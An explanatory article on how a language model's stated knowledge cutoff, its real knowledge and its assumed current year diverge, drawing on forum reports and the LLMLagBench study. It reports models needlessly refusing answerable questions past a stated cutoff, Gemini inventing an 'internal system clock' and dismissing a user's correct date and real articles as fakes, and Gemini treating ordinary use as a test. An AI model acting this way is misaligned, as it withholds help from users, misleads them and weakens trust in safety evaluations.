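# Stated knowledge cutoffs and how recent a language model's knowledge really is

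## What a knowledge cutoff is, and the dates that can disagree

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing, and the date at which that writing stops is the model's knowledge cutoff. A model with a cutoff of June 2025 cannot report the result of an election held that August unless someone supplies the news, for instance through a search tool.

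The cutoff date a developer states, the date the model gives when a user asks, and the date up to which its answers are accurate often differ, sometimes by more than a year. The model's answers also reflect an assumed current year, which may not match any of these dates.

People rely on these dates to judge how current a model's answer will be, for example on a tax question. Researchers who test whether a model can forecast markets need events whose outcomes could not have been in its training data. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts both the developer's stated cutoff and the model's own report of its cutoff among the safeguards used in such tests.

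### Training, and why a model has no clock

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of web pages, books, code and papers. Most of what the model can recall about the world comes from this stage. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations, and continues with methods that reward better answers.

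The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its models' training data, followed this order for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists pretraining, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to long documents, then fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for the two middle stages together and 45 billion for post-training, less than one percent of the pretraining figure.

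This matters for dates because the stages use texts written and collected at different times. Pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's facts about a year such as 2024, but a handful of post-training conversations can determine its answers about itself.

Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Ordinary use does not change them, so they are the same two years after release as on release day, and they do not track the current date. They also contain no log of the training. A training document carries a date only if its text includes one, and nothing marks which document is the newest. Because the pretraining text comes from before the model's release, any discussion of knowledge cutoffs in it is mostly about older models.

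Developers usually make up for this with a system prompt, which is text that the developer, or a company building on the model, places before the conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses one in its website and apps to give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation, according to its documentation page *System prompts*. Updates to those prompts do not apply to Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. The same model can therefore have the current date in one setting but not in another.

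### The four dates

The *published cutoff* is the date a developer gives for the end of a model's training data or of its reliable knowledge. These two dates could differ, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists them separately, although both are June 2026. The *self-reported cutoff* is the date the model gives if someone asks when its training data ends.

The *effective cutoff* is the date up to which a model knows a given source or topic, as measured by its performance. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Dated Data* to separate what a model retains of one source from the model's single stated cutoff. A model can be up to date on football and two years behind on the tax code. Anthropic's tutorial *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes model knowledge as solid on frequent topics and thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche". Knowledge of recent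 events is thin because people go on writing about a given month for years, and the last months before any cutoff have had little time to accumulate text.

A model's effective cutoff varies by source and topic, and within one topic its knowledge often tapers off gradually instead of stopping at a single date. A claim that a model's real cutoff is a year earlier than advertised is incomplete without the source or topic that was measured.

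The *assumed current year* is the year a model takes to be the present, whether it states that year or only reasons as if it were true. It should not simply be the year of the cutoff. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, but Anthropic released the model on September 1, 2026, and will not retire it before September 1, 2027. If the model assumed it was still June 2026, it would be wrong from the day it was released. Eight of its first twelve months in service fall in 2027, so without a date in the prompt, a sensible guess at the year would be later than anything in the training data.

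### An invented model with four different dates

Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron in October 2025, and a user opens it in March 2027 through a program that doesn't include a date in the prompt.

| Date | Heron | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Published cutoff | June 2025 | Read the developer's documentation |
| Self-reported cutoff | October 2023 | Ask Heron when its training data ends |
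| Effective cutoff for election results | April 2025 | Ask about elections in date order and see where accuracy drops |
| Effective cutoff for income tax rules | December 2023 | Do the same with tax rules |
| Assumed current year | 2024 | Ask Heron the year, or work it out from its arithmetic |

The user first asks about a tax allowance, which the government raised in January 2025. Heron's documentation gives a cutoff of June 2025, so the user has reason to expect the new figure. Heron gives the old one, with no sign that it is outdated, because nearly all its training text on tax predates the increase. Its effective cutoff for this topic is earlier than its published cutoff.

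Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) found a case of outdated advice given without a warning, which they report in *LLMLagBench*. They asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B an indirect question about whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024, but the model used older, less protective American thresholds, and its answer expressed no uncertainty. They estimate that the model's knowledge ended around October 2023, so it is very unlikely to have included the new rule. The answer could still have included a warning that such limits change.

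Next the user asks Heron who won a national election in November 2024. Heron would answer correctly in a quiz, but in conversation it replies that its training ended in October 2023 and it has no information. The self-reported cutoff is earlier than the effective one, so the user gets a needless refusal. Post-training can produce this behavior directly. Pęzik and colleagues caution that tuned models may decline questions past a declared cutoff even when their pretraining data runs later. If Heron instead reported a cutoff of December 2025, later than its effective cutoff, it might answer confidently about months for which it has no text.

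Finally, the user asks how long a bridge that opened in 2015 has been standing. Heron subtracts 2015 from 2024 and answers nine years, when the right answer is twelve. It recalled the opening date and subtracted correctly, but it used the wrong current year. The same mistake would make a contract that expired in 2026 appear to be still in force. Putting the current date in the prompt should fix this kind of error if the model uses it, but it would not help with the tax allowance, because a date doesn't add tax law to the weights.

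### Where a stated date can come from

When Heron answers "October 2023", that date has three possible origins.

A model's stated cutoff may come from its prompt. OpenAI's guide to the prompt format for gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, shows a system message with one line for the knowledge cutoff (2024-06) and another for the current date. Repeating that cutoff is useful to the user, but it is almost no evidence of what the model could work out about its own training, so anyone measuring a self-reported cutoff has to know whether the prompt contained one.

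The date may also come from fine-tuning examples. Developers write conversations that teach a model what to answer about itself, and Ai2's *Tulu 3 Datasets* include a public set of 24. In these examples, the assistant says that its name is Tülu and that Ai2 built it. None of the 24 gives a cutoff, but a developer could easily add one that did, and the model might then give that date regardless of what its pretraining data held. Developers may also introduce a date by accident, if the example conversations include an older model's answers about its own cutoff. Examples can also become outdated. One of the 24 still describes Ai2's OLMo model as "expected in early 2024", so a model that learns this answer will describe OLMo as upcoming even though it has already been released.

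Without either, the model has to infer a date from what it knows, or it may simply give the date that most often follows such a question in writing about chatbots. In both cases the answer is likely to be too early, because the training data contains relatively little text from its last months and its discussions of cutoffs mostly concern earlier models. This expectation is based only on the data, and whether a particular model behaves this way has to be measured.

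A user who sees only the answer cannot tell these origins apart, but researchers sometimes can, by removing the system prompt or training copies of a model on altered examples.

### Stated belief and belief in use

Two more terms help compare a model's answers about dates with the rest of its behavior. A *stated belief* is the answer a model gives when asked about a matter. A *belief in use* is what its other answers, reasoning or actions presuppose about the same matter. Someone who says the ice on a pond is safe but walks the long way round has a stated belief and a belief in use that disagree. For a language model, "belief" is shorthand for a pattern in its outputs and implies nothing about an inner life.

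Heron gives October 2023 as the end of its training data. If it names the winner of the November 2024 election in another conversation, that answer uses information from after its stated cutoff. Its answers can also be inconsistent about the current year. Heron might answer "2025" when asked directly but calculate the bridge's age as if it were 2024.

A gap between two of the four dates raises a question about the model's beliefs only if one of them is its self-reported cutoff or its assumed current year. When the published cutoff is later than the effective cutoff for tax rules, for example, the developer's documentation doesn't match the model's performance, but neither date comes from the model's own statements.

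A model's claim about its knowledge cutoff is easier to check than most claims it might make about itself. There is no agreed scale for checking a claim that it is cautious or has no preferences. For cutoffs, many developers publish a date, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* treats the model's release date as a strict upper bound, except where a later system prompt adds newer information. Disagreements between dates can also be measured in months or years, so researchers can compare models and ask whether a gap is larger than the measurement error.

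Researchers can also estimate the effective cutoff in several independent ways. They can score the model's answers to questions about dated events, or measure how well it predicts text from each month. Where a developer has released the training data, they can search it to see which versions of a document were included. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marc Marone, who worked on *Dated Data*, says his team ran the same analysis on some closed models but could not verify the findings this way, as it could for Olmo.

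Dates have one drawback as a test case. Users ask about them so often that developers have good reason to include them in prompts and fine-tuning examples. A model's answer may then reflect what its developer wanted it to say more than what the model could work out for itself.

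## Deployed systems: published dates, system prompts and models that doubt the year

Developers don't all mean the same thing by a published cutoff, and Anthropic has published three different months for one model. These differences complicate what should be the simplest of the four dates to establish, since anyone can look it up. The self-reported cutoff is also hard to interpret in deployed products, because a hidden prompt often supplies the answer. Some models have even disputed the current year when users told them what it was.

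### Published cutoffs in late 2026

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for all four of the company's current models: Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives an exact day, April 30, 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card (a short public description of a model and its limits), gives March 2026 as the cutoff. It adds an unusual qualification that in some domains users may find the model's knowledge stops at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The two dates are fourteen months apart, and the card doesn't name the domains, so someone with a tax question can't tell which date applies.

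Google doesn't explain in the card how this happened either. It built Gemini 3.8 Flash on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the January 2025 date applies to the whole family. So a plausible guess is that the family shares one round of pretraining that ended in January 2025, and that Google later trained some members on newer text about selected subjects.

### Anthropic's two dates

Anthropic distinguishes two cutoffs that other developers usually combine. The *training data cutoff* is the date of the newest material used in training. The *reliable knowledge cutoff* is the date up to which the model's knowledge is, in Anthropic's words, "most extensive and reliable". In its Transparency Hub, a collection of model summaries, Anthropic (2026) lists a training data cutoff of March 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

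The gap has varied between models. It was two months for Sonnet 4 and six months for Sonnet 4.5, for which the Hub gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 and public web data ending in July 2025. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026, so there is no gap.

A gap of zero means that the model knows the final month of its data about as dependably as the months before it, which is hard to reconcile with how little recent text training data normally contains. Rounding to whole months may hide a gap of a few weeks. Anthropic also lists synthetic data (text generated by other models) among its training sources, and a developer could use such text to add coverage of recent events. But Anthropic gives no test or threshold for "reliable", so an outsider can't recompute the date to check it.

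When Anthropic gives only one cutoff date, it seems to be the reliable one. The comparison table in Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Sonnet 4.6* has a single "knowledge cutoff" column, and its entry for Sonnet 4.6 matches the reliable date in the page's specifications. The June 2026 figure for the four current models is therefore probably their reliable cutoff too.

### Three months for Claude Sonnet 4.6

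Secondary sources variously report that Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 17, 2026, has a cutoff of May 2025, August 2025 or January 2026. All three dates come from Anthropic. Besides the documentation page and the Transparency Hub, they appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long technical report that accompanied the release, and in a help-center article, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

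| Where the date appears | What it describes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card | End of the public web data | May 2025 |
| Anthropic, Transparency Hub | End of the most reliable knowledge | May 2025 |
| Anthropic, documentation | Reliable knowledge cutoff | August 2025 |
| Anthropic, help center | End of the training data | August 2025 |
| Anthropic, documentation | Training data cutoff | January 2026 |

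Some of this can be reconciled, because the system card gives a date only for the public web data. It gives none for the other training data it lists: non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. That data could easily run to January 2026, the month before release, even though the web data stopped in May 2025.

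The help center's August 2025 date for Sonnet 4.6 looks like a mix-up between Anthropic's two kinds of date. According to the article, the model "was trained on data up until August 2025", but the documentation lists August 2025 as its reliable date, not the end of its training data. The article's July 2025 date for Sonnet 4.5 does match the end of training data in the Hub. A reader comparing the two models from this list would conclude that Sonnet 4.6 has one more month of training data, when the difference in the documentation is six months.

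The reliable dates in the Hub and the documentation describe the same quantity but differ by three months, so no choice of definitions reconciles them. If the public web data really ended in May, dependable knowledge of June, July and August would have to come from the undated sources, which seems unlikely. The Hub also gives May 2025 for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so Anthropic may have copied the wording from one entry to the next. *Models overview* refers readers to the Hub for both cutoffs of every model, but the Hub has only one date for Sonnet 4.6 and no cutoff entry for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 or Fable 5.1.

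The difference between these published dates affects any check of a model's self-reported cutoff. Suppose Sonnet 4.6, with no date in its prompt, answered "May 2025". A tester who relied on the Hub would mark the answer exactly right, while one who used the documentation's training date would record an error of eight months. For this model, any error smaller than that could result from the tester's choice of page.

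### How a prompt supplies the date

The system prompt is part of the text that a model continues. If it gives the cutoff as June 2024 and the user asks for the cutoff, by far the most likely continuation is "June 2024", almost regardless of what the model would have answered otherwise.

Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language documentation page, reproduces the model's English system prompt, dated June 9, 2026. The prompt tells the model that its reliable knowledge ends in January 2026 and that it should answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from the current date, which the software fills in. If a user mentions an event after January 2026 that the model can't look up, the model should neither confirm nor deny it. If asked who holds some office, it should give its latest information and warn that this may be out of date.

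When Fable 5 answers "January 2026" in the Claude app, it is repeating Anthropic's figure. A tester can't be sure what else is in the model's context. Anthropic says the published prompt is used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats begin with versions it doesn't publish. Users can also switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages that give a different cutoff may be accurate, according to the Fable 5 prompt.

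Prompts can supply facts as well as dates. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that again reproduces an English prompt, includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, to comply with US export controls and restored access on July 1. The Transparency Hub lists a knowledge cutoff of May 2026 for Opus 5, and according to the prompt, the model knows of the suspension "only from this notice". A user who asked Opus 5 about the suspension in the app would get a correct answer and might wrongly conclude that its training data ran into July.

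The system prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and took office on January 20, 2025, which the model should already have known. The programmer Simon Willison, who compared successive versions of the prompt, wrote that without this line the model would deny that Trump was president, partly because of its cutoff and partly because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026.

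The cutoff can't fully explain this. Even May 2025, the earliest of the dates Anthropic has published for the 4.6 models, is four months after the inauguration, so the training data must have contained a great deal about it. But the data also contained four years of text in which Joe Biden was president and claims that Trump had won were false, and this older and larger body of text apparently had more influence.

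### GPT-5.4 and the line reading 2024-06

OpenAI seems to have put an outdated cutoff in the system prompt of one of its models. On the company's developer forum, dmarkin reported in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as 2024-06 and refused to "state reliably" anything that happened later. When asked whether its system prompt mentioned a cutoff, the model answered yes and gave the same date. dmarkin explained that OpenAI adds this prompt to every API request, separately from any prompt the developer supplies, and that it also contains the current date.

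Another participant reproduced the behavior and noted that OpenAI's documentation gave August 31, 2025. A third got news up to June 2025 out of the model without web search. The stated date was therefore fourteen months earlier than the published one, and about a year earlier than the latest news a casual user could get from the model. The model had information about late 2024 but would not confirm it, which is the same needless refusal as Heron's in the previous section, this time in a real product.

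The evidence that the line exists is the model's description of a prompt that users can't see, and models sometimes invent such descriptions. Invention is less likely here because two people got the same date, and because the prompt layout that OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models has a cutoff line with exactly this form and date. An old template that nobody updated would explain everything in the thread, though that is a guess. The report of news up to June 2025 is weaker evidence, since the user gave no examples.

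GPT-5.5 may have had the same line in its system prompt. On the same forum, the full title of *Stealth Model Swap?* reports that GPT-5.5 claimed a cutoff of June 2024 and raises the suspicion that OpenAI had quietly substituted an older model. Someone replied that a system prompt containing that date was the more likely cause, which seems right given what had happened with GPT-5.4. They also advised developers to assume, when writing software, that they can't learn the cutoff by asking the model.

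Only OpenAI can remove the line and test what GPT-5.4 would output without it. Researchers have had to use prompts they control, including in experiments that insert a year.

### Gemini 2.5 and the dates "far in the future"

Google's Gemini models have assumed the wrong current year. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, begins with a user who was debugging a script on April 3, 2025. Gemini 2.5 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the user found a remark there that the dates in the script's output were "far in the future". The model attributed this to a wrongly set clock on the user's machine.

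When the user asked what day the model thought it was, the model apologized for exaggerating with the word "far", since April 3, 2025 was only about a year away. It did not recognize that it had the year wrong. The user then told it that today was April 3, 2025. In its reasoning, the model considered a typo (most likely), a sincere mistake, a test, or a computer with the wrong date, but not that the user might be right. It replied that, according to its "internal system clock", the date was April 3, 2024.

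A language model has no such clock, so the model had made up a source for its assumption. It had also taken the day and month from the user and changed only the year. Its stated belief matched the belief it used: it reasoned as if the year were 2024 and, when asked, said that it was.

The date the model assumed, April 2024, was also earlier than the end of its training data. Google's published cutoff for Gemini 2.5 is January 2025, nine months later. This fits the expectation that a model will guess too early, and suggests that one participant in the thread was wrong to argue that if a model answers 2024, its knowledge must end in 2024.

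Others in the thread had the same problem in their work. One described troubleshooting Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts, while the model kept blaming a wrong date in the environment. The user took a while to realize that the model was mistaken about the current date. Another uploaded a picture from a security camera, and the model replied that the year on it was wrong.

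Participants disagreed about the cause. One found that Gemini gave the correct date on its own website but said it was May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Someone replied that the consumer site gives the model tools to look up the date, while AI Studio provides none by default. But another user said the AI Studio version had given the correct date a few days earlier, so Google must have changed something. The participants never resolved this. On either account, the correct date came from outside the weights, and the model defaulted to 2024 without it.

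### Gemini 3: right answers, doubtful reasoning

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, again with a cutoff of January 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had early access and described on X the best-known exchange, in which the model refused to accept that it was 2025. When he showed it genuine articles and images from that year, it called them AI-generated fakes and pointed out supposed giveaways. Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. Once the tool was on, the model ran its own search and accepted the date. Karpathy suspected that this was an early version with a stale system prompt, so the exchange may not reflect the model that Google released.

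In this exchange the model rejected what the user supplied but accepted what it retrieved with its own search tool. Researchers have since run controlled tests of whether models accept supplied passages about later events. Search did not always solve the problem, however. In February 2026 a user of Gemini 3 Pro published extracts from its reasoning on several everyday questions, in which the model doubted the search results it had received.

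The model correctly named Pete Hegseth when asked who leads the US Department of War, but its reasoning treated news pages dated 2026 as signs of satire or an alternate reality. When asked about the leading language models, it classified GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, as speculation about the future. On a question about the vice president hosting a talk show, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing how it handled fictional scenarios. The prompt for that question gave the current date, February 12, 2026, and the model took this as further evidence of a test.

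This user reported that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, but that the model used up time and tokens building elaborate hypotheticals. In one extract, the model planned to present what it took to be a forecast as if it were current news.

A bad assumption about the year can outweigh good evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially sees a 1 percent chance that the year is 2026, and that a page of 2026 news is 20 times as likely to turn up if the year really is 2026 as if someone has staged a test. The page moves the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, or about 17 percent, so a test is still more likely. More pages of the same kind add little, because anyone who staged one could have staged them all. That would explain why Karpathy had no success with article after article. A model that started at 50 percent would reach 95 percent after a single page.

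Gemini may not compute anything like this, but its mistake is probably in the starting assumption, as in the example. News from after the cutoff is normal input for a released model.

Unlike Gemini 2.5, the model accepts 2026 in its answer but treats it as a fiction in its reasoning. The extracts don't establish that the model believes it is 2024 and is only playing along. A model trained to consider alternatives may write out a doubt that has no effect on its answer. The reasoning that Google displays can also be a summary of what the model generated, which may overstate a passing doubt. Showing that the doubt affects the model's behavior would require a case in which it changes the answer, or an experiment that removes it.

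A model that mistakes ordinary use for a test concerns safety researchers even when its answers are correct. In its summary for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic explains that safety evaluations are harder to trust if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic's models have usually raised that suspicion in artificial settings. Most of Claude Opus 4.7's remarks about being tested, for instance, followed inconsistencies in simulated tool results. Gemini 3, however, raised the suspicion in response to real news and a correct date.

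### How often it happens, and whether it continues

These reports show that the behavior occurs and what form it takes. The Gemini 2.5 thread is particularly useful because it includes the model's reasoning at length, so a reader can follow the mistake step by step. Several independent users also describe similar exchanges, so a one-off glitch is unlikely.

These forum posts can't show how often the failure happens. People post a conversation when a model keeps responding as if it were last year, but rarely when it gets the date right or the date never comes up. If a product has many millions of users, a failure in one out of 100,000 conversations would still produce plenty of threads. The February 2026 user said that the doubts appeared often, but chose the questions with the problem in mind and asked about current events, where it is most likely to appear. The posts also seldom include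 the full prompt, the tool settings and the exact model version, any of which can change the outcome.

It is unclear whether Gemini models released later in 2026 still reason this way. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a general cutoff of March 2026, which should help, since a model trained on plenty of text from 2025 is less likely to treat 2026 as implausible. But its cutoff in some domains is January 2025, 20 months before Google DeepMind published the card in September. A question in one of those domains could still return search results that the model treats as implausibly futuristic.

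Anthropic was still taking precautions in November 2026. The notice in the Opus 5 prompt describes the suspension of the two models and includes an instruction that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". This doesn't prove that Opus 5 would otherwise have denied it, but Anthropic evidently thought the risk worth addressing in a prompt that precedes a great many conversations.

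## Tests with dated news questions, set against the cutoff the model reports

LLMLagBench, the test that found the outdated advice on lead, puts the same questions to 35 models, so it can show how often self-reported cutoffs are wrong and in which direction. Forum threads can't show this, because they come only from people who happened to notice a model getting its dates wrong. Whenever a model's stated cutoff differs from the one its developer published, the model's date is earlier, often by more than a year. The errors are more mixed when the stated cutoff is compared with the point where the model's knowledge of the news drops.

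### How LLMLagBench dates a model's knowledge

Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025 and grouped them by story within each day. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, drafted some 8,400 questions, which the team checked by hand, keeping 1,713, or about seven for each week. A question qualified only if nobody could have answered it reliably before the news broke. This rule allows a question about when Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive, but excludes one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. The questions come from eleven British and American news sites, so the result is an effective cutoff for English-language news.

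Each model receives a question with instructions to answer briefly and without speculating, or to write "I don't know." DeepSeek-V3 then compares the answer with a reference answer and scores it 0 for no agreement, 1 for partial agreement or 2 for full agreement. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores matched those of two human annotators well (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 and 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In a separate pass, DeepSeek-V3 marks refusals and evasions, because a refusal scores 0, just as a wrong answer does.

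Pęzik and colleagues turn 1,713 scores into a date using PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), an algorithm that Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011) published in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*. PELT cuts a sequence into stretches and treats the score within each stretch as level. It adds up how badly the scores fit the average of their own stretch, adds a fixed penalty for every cut, and chooses the set of cuts, or changepoints, with the lowest total. To save computation, it prunes candidate dates once it can prove that they will never be part of the best answer.

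Suppose a model's average monthly score is 1.5 for the first four months, 1.1 for the next four and 0.1 for the last four. If we measure misfit as the squared distance from the average, the totals are as follows.

| Cuts | Misfit | Total with a penalty of 0.2 | Total with a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| One, after month 8 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Two, after months 4 and 8 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

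PELT reports two changepoints with the small penalty and only the big drop with the larger one. Pęzik and colleagues don't give the penalty they used. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension that finds the changepoints for a whole range of penalties, which would show whether a model's changepoints remain when the penalty is higher.

PELT also fits flat steps whatever the shape of the data, so it will return one or more sharp dates even if a model's knowledge fades gradually.

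### Seventeen early, six equal, none late

LLMLagBench compares each model's changepoints with its published cutoff and the date it gave when asked. These are eight of the 35 models.

| Model | Published cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
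| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023, March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
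| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral) | none | November 2024 | February 2023, July 2024 |

Pęzik and colleagues list a published cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. Seventeen of those models report an earlier date, and six report the same month. At least half of the 17 are off by 13 months or more.

Three of the 17 cases are weak. Cohere's Command A reports a cutoff of June 2024, and its published date is July 1, 2024, which is hardly an error. AI21's Jamba Large is one month early measured against one of its two published dates. The published date for Kimi K2 comes from a third party's website, not from its developer, Moonshot. The other 14 cases come from five developers and are all at least six months early, so the direction of the error doesn't depend on these three.

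A model often knows little about the last months of its data, so the published cutoff can overstate how recent its knowledge is. If the last changepoint is used as the effective cutoff instead, 20 models report a date that is too early, four name the right month and nine report a date that is too late. These counts exclude Mixtral, which answered only "2023", and a small Qwen model that scored too low for PELT to find any changepoint. By this measure, most models still understate their cutoff, but not all do.

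### gpt-oss-120b and Grok-4

gpt-oss-120b has the largest error among the models with a published cutoff, tied with its smaller sibling gpt-oss-20b. It reports September 2021, which is 34 months before OpenAI's date and two years before its only changepoint. Its average score is 0.72 before September 2023 and 0.19 afterwards, while refusals rise from 5.9 to 32.2 percent. A user who believed the model would discard two years of news that it knows about as well as it knows any news.

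The changepoint is also ten months earlier than the published cutoff, and Pęzik and colleagues conclude that the model's reliable knowledge ends in September 2023. The month-by-month scores on their leaderboard fall fairly gradually, from 0.79 for 2022 to 0.46 for 2023, 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. The training data should contain nothing from 2025, so 0.11 is roughly what the model would score by guessing, and its score for 2024 is about twice that. OpenAI's date can therefore be correct as the end of the training data, even though the model would give a user little useful information about 2024.

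Grok-4 is a clearer case, because its scores are high and then fall abruptly. xAI's published cutoff is November 2024, and the first changepoint PELT detects is November 18, 2024. The cutoff the model reports is October 2023 (November 2023 in the paper's text). On the leaderboard it averages 1.68 for questions about 2023 and 1.60 for those about January to October 2024, so its performance barely changes after the cutoff it reports. Its scores then drop to 1.25 for November, 1.00 for December and 0.23 for January 2025.

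Grok-4 rarely declines these questions either. Up to the first changepoint, it refuses 6.5 percent of the time. That figure covers everything back to January 2021, so the refusals could be concentrated in 2024. But a refusal earns 0 and a perfect answer earns 2, so an average of 1.60 means the model refused at most a fifth of the questions. After the last changepoint, it refuses 77 percent. The model therefore does decline when it lacks an answer, but it starts doing so more than a year after its self-reported cutoff, which matters for whether the stated date is a belief that the model uses.

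### Where the reported dates seem to come from

Many of the wrong answers match the published cutoff of a different model. September 2021 was the published cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and OpenChat 3.5 all report that month, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two answers. October 2023 is the published cutoff of GPT-4o, and Grok-3, Grok-4, DeepSeek V3.1, Amazon's Nova Pro and Mistral's Ministral 8B also give that date. One would expect this pattern if models picked up their answers from text about popular chatbots or text those chatbots wrote. The evidence is circumstantial, and some of the matches may be coincidences.

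Prompts explain at least some of the correct answers. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined the chat templates of six open models. A chat template is code shipped with a model that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. The templates for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 insert the line "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" before the user's first message. Of the six models whose self-reports equal the published date, four are Llama models, and two of those are versions of Llama 3.1. With the standard template, those two could answer correctly by repeating that line. Llama 3.3 also reports December 2023, probably because of a similar line, but the paper did not cover its template or that of Llama 4 Scout, the fourth Llama model in the group.

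A model doesn't always report the cutoff in its template. The gpt-oss template inserts a cutoff of June 2024, as Zahran and colleagues confirm, yet both gpt-oss models reported September 2021 when Pęzik and colleagues tested them. Either the service that ran the models left the line out or the models didn't use it. The LLMLagBench paper doesn't give the wording of the cutoff question or the system prompt, so there is no way to tell which. Ministral's reported cutoff of October 2023 might also come from a prompt, since the default system message of another Mistral model, Mistral Small, dates that model's knowledge to October 1, 2023.

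Excluding the Llama models, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o report the same cutoff their developer published, and GPT-3.5's date, September 2021, is too early. The January 2024 version in the test averages 0.93 for events from October 2021 to April 2022, then falls to 0.18, so its training data evidently included some text from those seven months. A match between the reported and published cutoffs is therefore weak evidence that either date is right about what the model knows.

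Related models can report different cutoffs even when their last changepoint is the same. Mistral Medium 3 and Medium 3.1 both have changepoints in February 2023 and July 2024, but the older model reports December 2023 and the newer one November 2024. Three DeepSeek models whose last changepoint is July 2024 report September 2023, October 2023 and July 2024. The correct answer came from R1, which reasons at length before it replies. One answer per model is too little evidence to show that reasoning helps a model work out its own cutoff, especially since Gemini 2.0 Flash gave two different dates.

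### Models that report too late a date

Of the nine models that report a cutoff later than their last changepoint, four are the Llama models. They give Meta's published date, but their knowledge of news drops earlier, three months before that date for Llama 3.1 70B and nine months before it for the much smaller 8B version. The 8B version is less knowledgeable throughout, so this difference could appear even if Meta trained both on the same text.

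Mistral Medium 3.1 reports a cutoff of November 2024, four months later than the test indicates, and Mistral publishes no cutoff that would explain the model's answer. The model's scores fall from 0.82 in June 2024 to 0.49 in July, 0.29 in August and 0.23 in September, and are almost all zero from October onward. It scores 0 on questions from November, though someone who trusted its stated cutoff would expect it to know about that month's American election.

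Kimi K2's reported cutoff, April 2025, is three months after its last changepoint, and Ministral 8B's is nine months after. The gaps for Command A and Gemini 2.5 Flash are two months and one month, in the same direction. Differences that small may be noise. On the leaderboard, a few of the same changepoints have shifted by about a month, and the one for gpt-oss-20b has moved from July to September 2023.

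### Eleven models with a changepoint in the same fortnight

Claude Sonnet 4 averages 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on text ending in early 2023 and then added a limited amount of newer material. They also interpret two changepoints in other models as possible traces of separate training phases.

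The dates are a problem for this reading. PELT puts the first changepoint on February 19 or 26, 2023, for eleven of the 22 models that have more than one changepoint. Those eleven come from nine developers (AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and OpenAI). Nine companies are very unlikely to have ended a round of pretraining in the same fortnight, especially since they released these models over more than a year. A better explanation is something the models have in common, and the obvious candidates are the questions and the web.

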